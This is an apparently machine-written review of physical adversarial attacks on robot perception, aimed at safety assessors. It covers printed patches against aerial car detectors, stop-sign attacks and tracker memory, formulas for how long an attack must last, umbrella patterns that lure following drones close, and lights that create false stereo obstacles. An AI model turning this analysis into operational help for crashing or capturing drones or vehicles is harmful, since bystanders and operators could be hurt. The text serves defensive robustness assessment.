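A screen can show colours that ink can't. Attackers usually allow for this by adding a penalty, the non-printability score, to the quantity they minimise. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, write it as

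$$\text{NPS}(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_{u,v} - c \rVert_2$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $p_{u,v}$ is its colour at position $(u,v)$, and $C$ is a list of printable colours. The first penalty adds up the distances between the colour at each position and the nearest colour in $C$. A second penalty discourages sharp changes between neighbouring positions, which keeps the pattern smooth enough to reproduce.

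The list $C$ is normally generic. Shrestha and colleagues instead measured their own printer by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also 46% less saturated on average. They then computed one kind of decal from evenly spaced screen colours and another from the measured inks, with all other settings identical. They ran each optimisation three times and tested the results on eleven models: six segmentation models, four object detectors and one model that takes the object's name as text. They gave the last model three wordings, which made thirteen test conditions.

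The duller inks did not reliably weaken the attack. The measured-ink decals were more effective against three of the six segmentation models and less effective against the text-guided model and two of the four detectors. These tests were simulated, so they show the effect of limiting the optimiser to the printer's colours, but not the effect of printing the decal. A defender still can't assume that an attack will fail because its colours are hard to print.

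Combining practical constraints can make an attack much less effective. With a smaller 1.2 m decal, the success rate against one segmentation model fell from 4.2% with no constraints to 0.1% when the pattern had to be coarse, smooth, limited to a few colours and similar to an ordinary cargo marking. The comparison does not show which constraint caused the drop.

### Printed patches seen from the air

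Du and colleagues report the clearest success with a physical attack. Earlier aerial patches had been tested only digitally. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes one that reduced a detector's performance by 47%, but Du and colleagues note that its makers never photographed a printed copy from the air.

They had white-box access to the car detector they attacked. They photographed two sites from above and optimised patches on those pictures. Then they placed printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony 40 m above a street and from a drone at 60 m over a car park. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 m by 0.8 m on the car's roof. The other, used only on the street, was three strips on the ground around the car, each 20 cm wide.

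The tests measured the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. On the street, cars with a roof sheet kept between 20% and 34% of their normal score on average. In the car park, the three cars kept 21%, 51% and 75%. With the strips, the two cars tested kept 43% and 75%.

The physical trial had no sheet with a random pattern for comparison, which makes these figures harder to interpret. In the digital tests, a random roof sheet by itself reduced scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park, while the optimised sheets reduced them by 71% and 88%. Compared with those random sheets, the physical street result is strong, because the cars' scores fell far more than a random print would explain. The car park result is mixed, because the scores of two of the three cars fell no more than they did with a random sheet in the digital tests. A car can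 also still be detected after its score drops. One that normally scores 0.9 and keeps 75% of that is still above 0.5, the threshold the researchers used for a detection when they prepared their data.

Woo and Lee repeated the digital part in June 2026. In their digital images, the ground strips reduced objectness by 86% and the roof sheet by 73%, but in the physical figures they reported for outdoors, the roof sheet did better. Those physical figures are not independent evidence, because the table cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven values and both totals of video frames match the 2021 trial. Du and colleagues had already noted the reversal.

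Woo and Lee suggest that a roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view, while small position errors disrupt the alignment between a car and strips on the ground. This is plausible, but the reversal was observed with only two parked cars on one sunny street. The reversal also depends on the measure used. By mean average precision, the roof sheet was already slightly ahead in Woo and Lee's digital images, lowering the detector's score from 56 to 6, while the strips lowered it to 7.5. An assessor with time for only a few physical tests should therefore not choose the placement from digital results alone.

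The desert trial by Hartnett and colleagues, mostly RAND Corporation researchers, had the opposite result. They fixed printed 4-by-4-foot patches to the Jeep's roof, laid others on the ground, and recorded 22 drone videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). They ran four detectors on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They concluded that the real-world threat might be overstated.

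The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the patches were badly matched to the robot's view. With a 60-degree lens, a patch would have spanned only about 17 pixels from 400 feet. One pattern had been optimised at 160 pixels across on satellite images, where that width corresponds to 48 m on the ground, so the print was about 40 times too small in each direction. Patches like this tolerated very little change of scale. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. Only one patch had any training for different sizes, and it did no better. Two of the four detectors also performed very poorly on clean overhead test images. The prints did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing alone had not destroyed their effect. The trial is good evidence that a patch fails when its maker ignores the robot's view, but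 it provides little evidence about how a patch designed for that view would perform.

Shrestha and colleagues designed their attack for the drone's view, but their physical test also showed no effect. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances, so that each model covered as many pixels as a full-size vehicle seen from a drone. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated altitudes, the detector found the vehicle every time, with and without the decal. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% (the 95% upper bound), so the test does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation for near-vertical views. Even that bound is too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and so were not fully independent.

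The choice of model also limits the result. In simulation, the decals worked mainly against segmentation models. Their net success rate against the four detectors, after subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size, never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. The physical test had to use one of those detectors because the segmentation model located the toy vehicles properly in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs. Given the simulation results, a run of failures was roughly what to expect even if the decals had printed perfectly. The researchers warn against citing the bound for full-size vehicles outdoors. The one physical success came from a closer photograph, outside the simulated altitude range, which is consistent with the pixel count, but it is only one case.

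They also cite Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as two independent studies that show a gap between simulation and reality. Only the desert trial really supports that, because the other study takes its physical data from a trial that reported attacks transferring to the real world.

The failures don't outweigh the street result, because neither of the other physical trials gave the attacker all the advantages that Du and colleagues had. They had the detector's weights, optimised their patches on pictures of the same site from the same height, and used real cars. None of these studies shows a printed patch working from the air against a model the attacker had no access to. An assessor should therefore find out whether an attacker could get hold of the drone's detector and photograph the site from the drone's usual height. Getting the detector may be easy because, as Du and colleagues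 point out, some detectors come from open-source code.

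## Checking whether a wrong perception becomes a wrong motion

Even when an adversarial pattern seen through the camera fools the detector, the robot may still move correctly. In most robots, detections go first to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame into objects with a position and a speed. The planner and controller then use those objects. Any of these steps can discard an error, pass it on or enlarge it. The second check is to follow the error through these steps and work out how long the attacker must sustain it to change the robot's motion.

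### Errors that vanish, persist or grow

A tracker usually removes an error that lasts a single frame, because it starts following an object only after the detector has found it in $H$ consecutive frames and drops it only after $R$ consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) collected typical settings in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, uses $H = 4$ and $R = 6$, while one research tracker uses $H = 4$ and $R = 40$. At 30 frames per second, six misses take 0.2 seconds and forty take 1.3 seconds.

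Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding an object in each frame, independently of other frames. The chance of hiding it for six frames in a row is $0.9^6$, or 53%. For forty frames, it is 1.5%. The same attack could therefore be dangerous to a robot that moves wrongly after six missed frames in a row and almost harmless to one that does so only after forty, even if both use the same detector.

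A lasting bias is harder to remove, because averaging over many frames partly cancels random errors but not errors that always point the same way. If a robot misjudges its sideways speed by a constant 0.1 m/s, it will be a metre off course after 10 seconds. Safety limits may not catch this drift. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that each small deviation in a drone's path can look safe while the total becomes dangerous. But the attacker has to maintain the bias. Sun and colleagues note that a car led off its route may return to it if the influence stops.

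Other errors can build up because robots work in a closed loop, which means that their actions change what they sense next. The loop often corrects errors, since a car that drifts left sees the lane from a new position and steers back. But if the attack also works from the new position, the next error adds to the first. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this in drones that follow a person, where each error brings the drone closer and changes the next camera image.

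The fast loop that keeps a drone level offers little protection against wrong perception, because it gets its destination from the slower loop that processes the images. If that slower loop outputs the wrong position, a good levelling loop helps the drone fly there accurately.

### Critical duration

The assessor can now estimate how long a wrong movement has to last to cause harm. The critical duration is

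$$t^* = \frac{c}{v}$$

where $c$ is the clearance between the robot and the hazard, and $v$ is the robot's speed towards it. For a car drifting out of its lane, $v$ is the sideways speed, not the speed on the dashboard.

The attacker can stop before $t^*$ because a robot that perceives correctly again still needs time to react and room to stop. If it reacts after $t_r$ seconds and then slows at a constant rate $a$, it covers a further distance of $vt_r + v^2/(2a)$. The attack therefore only has to last

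$$t_{\text{attack}} = t^* - t_r - \frac{v}{2a}$$

The cases below are illustrations with round numbers, not measurements. An assessor should replace every input with the robot's own figures.

| Robot | Speed towards hazard | Clearance | $t^*$ (frames at 30 per second) | Assumed reaction and deceleration | Time the attack must last (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drifting sideways | 0.5 m/s | 1 m | 2 s (60) | 0.25 s, 1 m/s² | 1.5 s (45) |
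| Drone | 5 m/s | 3 m | 0.6 s (18) | 0.1 s, 10 m/s² | 0.25 s (7–8) |
| Vessel | 5 m/s | 500 m | 100 s (3,000) | 10 s, 0.05 m/s² | 40 s (1,200) |
| Robot arm | 0.25 m/s | 5 cm | 0.2 s (6) | 0.05 s, 2.5 m/s² | 0.1 s (3) |

The heavy vessel loses the most time, 60 of its 100 seconds, because it needs 300 of its 500 metres to react and stop. If a ship can turn away in a shorter distance, the assessor should use its turning figures instead.

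The drone's margin would fall to zero if it could brake only half as hard, so even a very brief attack could leave it unable to stop. A negative margin means that the robot was already moving too fast for its clearance before the attack. The car's margin holds only if the software corrects itself. An average driver, who needs 2.5 seconds to react according to Sato and colleagues, would be too late.

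These times apply to attacks that push a robot towards a hazard. An attack that hides a hazard has to keep working from when the robot could first detect the hazard until it is too late to stop. If the vessel's camera could first detect a buoy at 1,000 metres, the attack would have to hide it for 700 metres, or 140 seconds.

### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detection last long enough to change how a car drives. They put printed copies of the attacked signs at the roadside and filmed them from a car's direction of approach, from 45 metres away to 4. They divided the approach into nine stretches and measured how often a detector found the sign in each. They then made the detector in a simulated car, which also had a working tracker, planner and controller, miss the sign at the same rates. They tested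 five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

The attacks hid the sign from the detectors 45% of the time on average and 71% at best, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The attacks failed because of the distances at which they hid the sign. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker was already following it when the car had to brake.

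The stickers also caused only part of the 71%. It is an average over all nine stretches, and beyond 20 metres that detector never found the clean sign either. Over the four nearer stretches, the stickers cut the average detection rate only from 76% to 65%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The car's other software will not always prevent a wrong perception from becoming a wrong motion. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances between first detection and the last chance to brake. The car then ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, across six combinations of attack and speed. They excluded three other combinations because the car did not always stop for a clean sign in them. That is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, which reported that the car always stopped for clean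 signs at every speed.

Even the original attacks caused violations when the car braked more gently. At 35 mph, a car that slows at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, and one that slows at 3.4 m/s² needs 36. The gentler-braking car therefore has to start braking further from the sign, where the sign appears small and the attack works best. One original attack never succeeded against the harder-braking car, but against the gentler-braking one it succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of another driving system.

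The result also depends on the object. When the team digitally placed a published T-shirt pattern on filmed pedestrians, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, even before they redesigned the pattern. They report no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of those crashes the pattern caused.

All of these attacks had white-box access, and none was tested on a real car. The simulation also drew each missed detection independently. Real misses often come in runs, for example while glare covers the sign, and a tracker drops an object after a run of misses. The first experiment may therefore have underestimated the original attacks.

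### How memory changes the success rate

The later road test of commercial cars, by much the same team, pointed to a more lasting obstacle than a tracker, the cars' memory for signs. To estimate its effect, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $m$ windows, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign. If an attack succeeds in each window with probability $x$, the chances of hiding a real sign (success in every window) and of making a false one appear (success in at least one) are

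$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of making one appear is 97%.

For printed attacks measured outdoors, they applied a version of this formula in which $x$ varies with distance. One of the three white-box hiding attacks kept a hiding rate of 45% rather than falling to the very low rates reported earlier, so a strong attack can sometimes overcome memory. Against six models that the attackers had not used to compute their patterns, the average hiding rate fell from 39% to 13%. One of the same methods succeeded 64% of the time against such models when used to make a false sign appear.

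The formula assumes that success in one window is independent of success in the next. In the road test, repeated runs of the same combination always gave the same result, which is some reason to doubt this assumption. If a pattern that works in one window tends to work in the others, hiding is easier than the formula predicts. The road test also measured each attack's success by the sign on the car's display, so it does not show whether any car would have moved differently.

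Tests of other robots should therefore check how long the software keeps an object in memory after the sensors stop detecting it. If a drone stores obstacles in a map, it would be harder to hide a wall that it has already detected, but the drone might also keep avoiding an obstacle that never existed.

### Filters, spare sensors and fail-safes

False signals have to pass through a similar chain of software. In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (2024), Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues examined six types of attack on drones and other robotic vehicles: false satellite signals, jammed satellite signals, sound that disturbs motion sensors, magnetic interference with the compass, electromagnetic interference with the sensors' data lines, and images projected onto the floor below a drone. For each type, they considered the version earlier researchers had demonstrated and a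 worst case in which the attacker completely fools every sensor of that kind, for a total of 12 attacks.

At first, they could reproduce only six of the 12 attacks. They then built a program that simulates the same mission with and without an attack, so that the effects of wind or poor reception aren't mistaken for the attack's. To find the conditions each attack requires, the program varies the strength, timing and duration of the false readings, as well as the vehicle, sensors, software, flight mode, settings and surroundings. Under the right conditions, 11 of the 12 attacks succeeded. On average, an attack required 4.2 kinds of conditions on ArduPilot, an open-source control system, and 2.8 on PX4. (The paper's abstract gives 4.4 overall, which is higher than either.) The team also carried out 33 real attacks, and the results matched the simulations.

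Kim and colleagues checked 30,059 users' logs from real vehicles to see how common these conditions are. On average, 57% of the configurations were vulnerable, but that figure includes worst-case attacks that nobody has demonstrated. Only 101 of the logs came from ArduPilot, and the rest came from PX4.

None of the 101 logs met the conditions for crashing an ArduPilot vehicle with the demonstrated attacks that use false satellite signals or sound. For the worst-case versions, 58% of the logs met the conditions for false satellite signals and 64% met those for sound. Interference with the data lines was the only demonstrated attack whose conditions any of the logs met, at 64%. The team lacked the equipment for that attack and estimated its effect from another group's video, so this result is weaker evidence than the rest.

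Their simulations also show what stops an error:

- **Spare sensors:** When one or two of a drone's three gyroscopes gave false readings, its estimated tilt was briefly wrong by 20 degrees. The software then switched to an intact gyroscope and the drone recovered.
- **Filters:** In one comparison, ArduPilot filtered out the effects of sound even when it disturbed every motion sensor. A PX4 drone crashed with only one sensor disturbed, partly because PX4 leaves a filter inside the sensor switched off.
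- **Type of vehicle:** Sound that brought down a drone had no effect on a ground rover, which doesn't need to measure its tilt to stay upright.

Fail-safes sometimes made things worse. In another test, ArduPilot misclassified the false motion readings as vibration and switched to a less accurate method of estimating the drone's attitude, and the drone crashed. With that fail-safe off, the drone stayed stable for 50 seconds longer. Then a second fail-safe wrongly flagged the satellite receiver as faulty and stopped using its correct readings. With both off, a third changed the drone's heading based on the false readings, and the drone crashed again.

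These fail-safes were built for natural faults, in which the motion sensors are usually right. The drone stayed fairly stable when the researchers made the software trigger a different fail-safe, which can hand control to a pilot. Handing over control is little help if the drone is flying without a pilot.

### How long an attack must last against each robot

**Cars.** In the stop-sign study, if a car is travelling at 35 mph and brakes hard, an attack has to hide the sign in nearly every frame while the car is between about 45 and 20 metres away, which lasts 1.6 seconds or 48 frames. A false object needs only three or four consecutive detections to start a track, although the track may have to last longer before the planner brakes. For cars, false objects therefore deserve at least as much attention as hidden ones.

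**Drones.** An attacker may need to fool a fast drone near an obstacle for only a few frames. Flying slower lengthens $t^*$ and shortens the stopping distance. Suppose the warehouse drone flies at 1 m/s, a metre from the racks, and brakes at 5 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a wrong movement towards the racks would have to last 0.8 seconds, or 24 frames. A patterned carton stays in view for several seconds, so duration alone doesn't rule out the attack.

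Timing an attack is hardest against a **vessel**, because the error has to last for 40 seconds or more and a few bad frames hardly matter. A hull pattern also has to keep working as the distance closes from 1,000 to 300 metres and the number of pixels across it more than triples. A small, lasting error in position works better against a ship because it doesn't need such precision, but it gives the crew more time to notice.

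**Robot arms.** Timing protects robot arms least, because a printed pattern can lie on the work surface for hours and the arm in the table above has to be wrong for only three frames. If a learned policy carries out 0.2 seconds of movement before processing another image, a single wrong frame can move the arm the full 5 centimetres, with no tracker to discard the error. The assessor should therefore ask the supplier how far the arm can move between images and compare that distance with the clearance.

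## Drones: attacks on the camera

A drone close to an obstacle can crash after a few frames of wrong perception, but which errors matter depends on how the drone uses its camera. A drone that follows a person runs a tracker, which draws a box around that person in every frame. Many drones avoid obstacles by comparing images from two side-by-side cameras to calculate how far away each object is. A drone can also estimate its own motion by measuring how the scene shifts between frames and combining the result with its IMU readings. Before landing, it may look for a marker or clear ground.

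One camera unit may do several of these jobs. The quadrotor in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) carries an Intel RealSense D435i for both depth and stereo images, and estimates its motion from vision and inertial readings. An attack on that unit might corrupt both the drone's perception of nearby obstacles and its estimate of its position.

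### How free flight changes the attacker's task

A drone can approach from any side and at any height, and it tilts whenever it accelerates, so a pattern fixed to a wall or the ground must work from many more views than a patch on a road.

In the experiments that moved real drones, the attackers avoided this problem by making the attack follow the drone. A person pointed an umbrella at it, a second drone carried a patch into its view, or an operator kept lights pointed at its cameras. Aiming narrows the range of views again, but the attacker has to be nearby. Xie and colleagues computed their umbrella patterns for *FlyTrap* allowing for aiming errors of only 5 degrees in each direction and for 20 degrees of rotation. In simulation, the patterns worked about equally well up to 10 degrees off and much worse at 30.

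A drone can also fly sideways while its camera points forwards. *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) identifies this as a cause of collisions with obstacles outside the camera's view. An attacker who makes a drone swerve into such an obstacle therefore doesn't need to hide it from the camera.

Landing has some of the features that helped attackers on the road. The drone descends slowly towards a fixed spot, and a pattern beside that spot covers more pixels in the camera image as the drone gets closer. This argument is based on geometry rather than test results, but it is a good reason to include landing in a test plan.

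### Pulling a following drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, the attacker is the person the drone is following, such as a criminal avoiding the police or someone trying to stop a stalker. Xie and colleagues try to bring the drone close enough to catch with a net gun, attack with a short-range device or knock out of the air. Making the drone lose its target would achieve little, because the operator could select the target again.

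They report that most such drones control their distance by the size of the tracker's box. When tracking starts, the drone stores the size of the box. From then on, it flies forwards when the box shrinks and backwards when it grows. A person of height $s$ at distance $d$ has a height in the image of

$$p = \frac{fs}{d}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the drone starts at distance $d_0$, the stored height is $fs/d_0$. Now suppose the tracker reports $k$ times the true height. The drone stops moving when the reported height matches the stored one:

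$$k\,\frac{fs}{d} = \frac{fs}{d_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = k\,d_0$$

With $k = 0.5$ and a starting distance of 10 metres, the drone settles at 5 metres. There the person looks twice as tall as at the start, but the tracker reports half that height, so the box matches its stored size.

Here $k$ is a ratio of lengths. Xie and colleagues derive the same result, with an extra factor for the difference in size between umbrella and person. They define their ratio by area, but their proof treats it as a ratio of lengths. The difference matters when checking a tracker's logs, because a box with half the correct area has 71% of the correct height, so the drone would stop at 7.1 metres. The box must shrink to a quarter of the correct area to halve the distance.

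A constant error moves the drone once and then holds it there. The drone continues to approach only while

$$k < \frac{d}{d_0}$$

so from 10 metres, $k$ has to fall below 0.5 for the drone to pass the 5-metre mark, below 0.25 to pass 2.5 metres and to 0.05 to reach half a metre. The error has to keep growing as the drone closes in.

Xie and colleagues designed some of their patterns to do this. Their program uses drone footage to render the umbrella as it would look from a series of shorter and shorter distances. It then optimises a single pattern so that the tracker's box at each distance is small enough to draw the drone on to the next. The resulting pattern is nested, and its finer parts become visible as the drone approaches. When the researchers filmed printed umbrellas with these patterns, the tracker's box shrank further relative to the umbrella as the camera came closer. With patterns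 computed without this step, the tracker stayed locked on one region, and the size of its box relative to the umbrella hardly changed.

Sato and colleagues also had to predict how a victim's movement would change its view, but Xie and colleagues say that this lane-centring motion model does not generalise to drones. They don't explain why in detail, but the difference is fairly clear. A lane-centring model converts steering into sideways drift while the car advances along a known road. With a following drone, the attacker wants to change the distance to the target, and the tracker's error determines whether the drone advances at all.

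### White-box tests with a drone carried by hand

Xie and colleagues call their white-box tests closed-loop, but for safety an experimenter carried the purpose-built drone instead of flying it, moving towards the umbrella until the tracker's box returned to its stored size. They tested four trackers from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. The place and the person had both appeared in the videos they used to compute the patterns.

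Patterns without the progressive design brought the drone within 6 metres in every run for three trackers and in 86% of runs for the fourth, but never within half a metre. Progressive patterns, made for two of the trackers, brought it within half a metre in every run. The reported success rate for coming within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, was 100%, but this is less impressive if the starting points were a metre apart, because four of the seven would already have been within that range.

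These tests are good evidence that the tracker's error keeps growing when a real camera approaches a printed umbrella. They provide little evidence about flight, because a hand-held drone does not overshoot, respond late or drift in the wind.

### Flights with three commercial drones

The researchers then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
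|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 8 of 10 |

Ten flights leave a wide margin of error. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the DJI Mini's checks on the tracker's state. Starting distance may be another reason. By the formula, a drone that starts at 2 metres needs a $k$ of 0.25 to come within half a metre, while one that starts at 12 metres needs about 0.04. At such short range the attacker can also hit the drone, as the researchers did to the HoverAir with the umbrella in one demonstration.

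Only one of the printed umbrellas fooled these drones. Its pattern came from a single tracker, without the progressive design, and looks roughly like a standing person. In digital tests on trackers that the attacker had not used, simpler patterns like this one scored 13% on average and progressive ones 4%. The score is the share of frames in which the box is small, confident and inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of thresholds. So the progressive patterns, which can pull a known tracker all the way in, are worse at fooling an unknown one. The 100% in the white-box tests and the results of the commercial flights came from different patterns, so an assessor shouldn't combine them.

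A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten repeated tests, so subtracting that baseline leaves the attack's success rates unchanged. Other printed patterns of similar brightness also failed. Neither control shows whether the pattern had to be adversarial or only had to contain a small human figure. In the digital tests, a photograph of the target printed on the umbrella scored 36%, compared with 34% for the simpler patterns and 54% for the progressive ones. The photograph did much worse when the person and place differed from those in the picture. This much cruder design might also work on a commercial drone, but the researchers report no flights with it.

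Consumer drones typically follow people from up to 20 metres. In 4K phone footage, the patterns worked at that distance and in some cases at 30 or 40 metres. An umbrella one metre wide would span about 83 pixels at 20 metres with the 60-degree, 1,920-pixel camera from the earlier examples. The umbrella may not attract much attention either, since 79% of 200 people surveyed saw nothing abnormal about using one on a dry day.

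Software that looks for inconsistent tracking gave limited protection in digital tests. One check raised an alarm on 61% of inputs under the basic attack, but on only 3% after the researchers adapted their patterns to keep the box shaped like a person. Another, which compares the tracker with a separate detector and a model of human posture, still raised an alarm on 52% after adaptation. However, an ordinary umbrella also set it off 66% of the time, so an operator would probably switch it off in rainy weather.

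### Patches carried by another drone

*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting an adversarial patch on a second drone, three years before the *FlyTrap* paper appeared at a security conference. The target was a neural network for a palm-sized drone that follows people. The network takes images of only 160 by 96 pixels and outputs the person's position directly, without drawing a box around them. Because the attacking drone can fly to wherever the patch works best, the researchers optimised the patch's position in the image along with its pattern. On recorded images, this worked better than fixing random positions and optimising only the pattern.

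Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues then tested the idea in flight, with white-box access, in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023). The attacking drone carried two patches, one on each side, and turned to show whichever would push the victim in the intended direction. They aimed to make the victim follow a smooth path that moved half a metre to either side.

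With no attack, the victim drone followed a person and was on average 0.57 metres from the attacker's chosen path. The average error was 0.47 metres with only the attacking drone in view and 0.34 metres with both in view. The 0.34 figure can't be credited to the attack alone, because the researchers explain that the person drew the victim away from the attacker in the second half of that flight and happened to move in a way that reduced the error. The drop from 0.57 to 0.47 is small next to the variation during each experiment, which had a standard deviation of about 0.25 metres, and the researchers don't report how many times they repeated the flights. The result shows that a flying patch can distract a small drone from a person, but it is weak evidence for the "kidnapping" in the title.

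The patch also caused so much drag that the attacking drone could not move quickly. A larger aircraft might cope better but would be easier to notice. The umbrella in *FlyTrap* avoids the problem, and it is the clearest advance since 2023 because it worked on drones that people can buy. Other recent attacks on trackers are harder to apply when assessing printed patterns, because *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) alters benchmark videos digitally and *Banshee* (2026) uses sound to make a stabilised tracking camera switch targets.

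### False obstacles from projected light

A drone with two cameras calculates distance from the difference between the two images. If a point appears at horizontal position $p_l$ in the left image and $p_r$ in the right one, its distance is

$$z = \frac{fb}{p_l - p_r}$$

where $b$ is the spacing between the cameras. The software first has to decide which point in one image matches which point in the other. If it pairs two points that belong to different objects, the distance comes out wrong. Doubling the difference, for example, halves the calculated distance.

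In *DoubleStar* (2021), Zhou, Yan and colleagues aimed two bright lights at a drone's cameras. One light looks brighter in the left image and the other in the right, so the software matches the two as a single object that seems much closer than either light. Reflections inside the lens can have the same effect. The attacker doesn't need to know how the drone's software works or have access to its images.

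The researchers tested the attack on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 in flight, and their results are some of the best closed-loop evidence for any attack on a drone's camera. In one flight mode, the drone braked and hovered in front of an obstacle that wasn't there, even while the pilot pushed the control forwards. In another, it drifted off its path while following a subject, with the attacker about 7 metres away. The researchers could also make the drone shake from side to side by moving the lights. They give no success rate for these flights.

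The researchers measured range separately, with three attempts for each arrangement of the lights. The attack created a fake obstacle close enough to trigger avoidance from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 or 8 metres by day (the paper's figures differ slightly). The daytime tests were at 4,000 lux, about the level of an overcast day, and the researchers report that stronger light could make the attack fail. At night, the attack sometimes worked even with the lights outside the cameras' field of view, so an assessor should also count places that the drone can't see.

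Zhou and colleagues also flew the drone in rain, snow and a 20 mph wind, and the attack still worked. The drone flew at 1 m/s and a height of 2 to 3 metres, and the researchers acknowledge that higher speeds and altitudes make aiming harder. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports camera-guided flight at an average of 7 m/s. At that speed, a drone flying straight at the attacker would cross a 7-metre attack range in one second, compared with seven seconds at 1 m/s. However, if the attack does make a fast drone swerve, the drone has less time to avoid a real obstacle.

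The lights can also make an object seem further away than it is, which could be more dangerous than a needless stop. Zhou and colleagues mention crashing a drone into a tree as a possible goal, but their flight tests only used false obstacles.

The researchers repeated the attack on a RealSense camera that also projects an infrared pattern to measure depth. The false obstacle appeared every time, probably because the lights washed out the pattern, so the infrared system did not provide an independent check. The researchers expect lidar or another different kind of sensor to be harder to fool.

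### Printed patterns against depth and motion estimates

A printed pattern would suit an attacker who can't stay on the scene, but the evidence for printed attacks on depth estimation is weaker. *DepthVanish* (2025) used printed patches mounted on a white board to disturb the depth estimates of several stereo models and of a RealSense D435i, the same type of camera as on the quadrotor described above. The printed patches caused smaller errors in the models' estimates than patches in digital images did. The tests measured the depth map and didn't show whether a drone would brake, swerve or fly on.

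Transferring an attack between models is a problem here too. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested nine stereo models and found that patches optimised pixel by pixel consistently transferred poorly between them. It instead searches for structured patterns that violate the assumptions behind stereo matching. It tested the resulting patches on a vehicle with stereo cameras, not a drone.

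The main physical result on attacking a drone's estimate of its own motion is a 2022 study by Nemcovsky and colleagues. According to Hanfeld and colleagues, they placed patches at fixed positions, both in simulation and in the real world, and caused large errors in the estimated distance travelled. Unlike most earlier researchers, they accounted for sequences of images and different viewing angles. The attack caused an estimation error but not a collision. If such an error makes a drone drift steadily, the formula for critical duration gives the time until the drone hits something.

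Single-image attacks are less informative. Hanfeld and colleagues describe one on DroNet, a network that outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The attack pushed the outputs as far from the correct ones as possible without choosing a direction, so an attacker couldn't use it to plan where the drone would go.

### Which parts of the road method carried over

Expectation over transformation carried over to drones with little change. Xie and colleagues average over aim, rotation, brightness and colour, much as earlier researchers did for printed objects and signs. Attacks still work better when the attacker knows the victim's model, and an unknown model is still difficult to fool.

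To adapt car attacks to drones, researchers had to change the attack's goal and rebuild the motion model. An attack on a stop sign succeeds if the car mislabels the sign, but a drone that follows a person can label them correctly and still fly into them, because it uses the size of the bounding box around the person to control its distance. A test that records only whether the drone still detects the person would miss this attack.

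The attacks also had to be delivered differently, which affects who the likely attackers are. For a drone that follows people or flies near the public, the assessor should take umbrellas and lights seriously, since both have affected commercial products. The warehouse drone doesn't follow people, so its main risk is still a patterned carton that misleads its position estimate. That kind of attack has the least evidence from flights, so the assessor should fly the drone past a patterned carton and then a plain one, and compare the position errors.

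## Drones and vessels: false position, motion and identity signals

A drone can interpret its camera images correctly and still crash because another sensor gives it a false signal. Cars are partly protected against this because wheel sensors measure distance travelled, lane markings show where the road is, and the brakes can hold the car still if the software can no longer determine its position reliably. A multirotor, a drone held up by several rotors, has none of these protections and must measure its own tilt and rotation continuously to stay upright. A vessel floats without active control, but it drifts when the engine stops, and offshore it may go for hours without a landmark in view.

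Most drones combine their sensor data in a Kalman filter, a program that alternates between predicting the drone's state and correcting the prediction. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) describes the version in ArduPilot. Whenever new IMU data arrive, the filter uses them to predict the drone's tilt, speed and position. Less often, it corrects the prediction with data from the satellite receiver, the compass and the barometer, which measures height from air pressure. A false IMU reading can therefore affect the motors before the filter corrects it with data from the other sensors. A false satellite position acts more slowly but can take the drone much further off course.

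### Sound that disturbs gyroscopes

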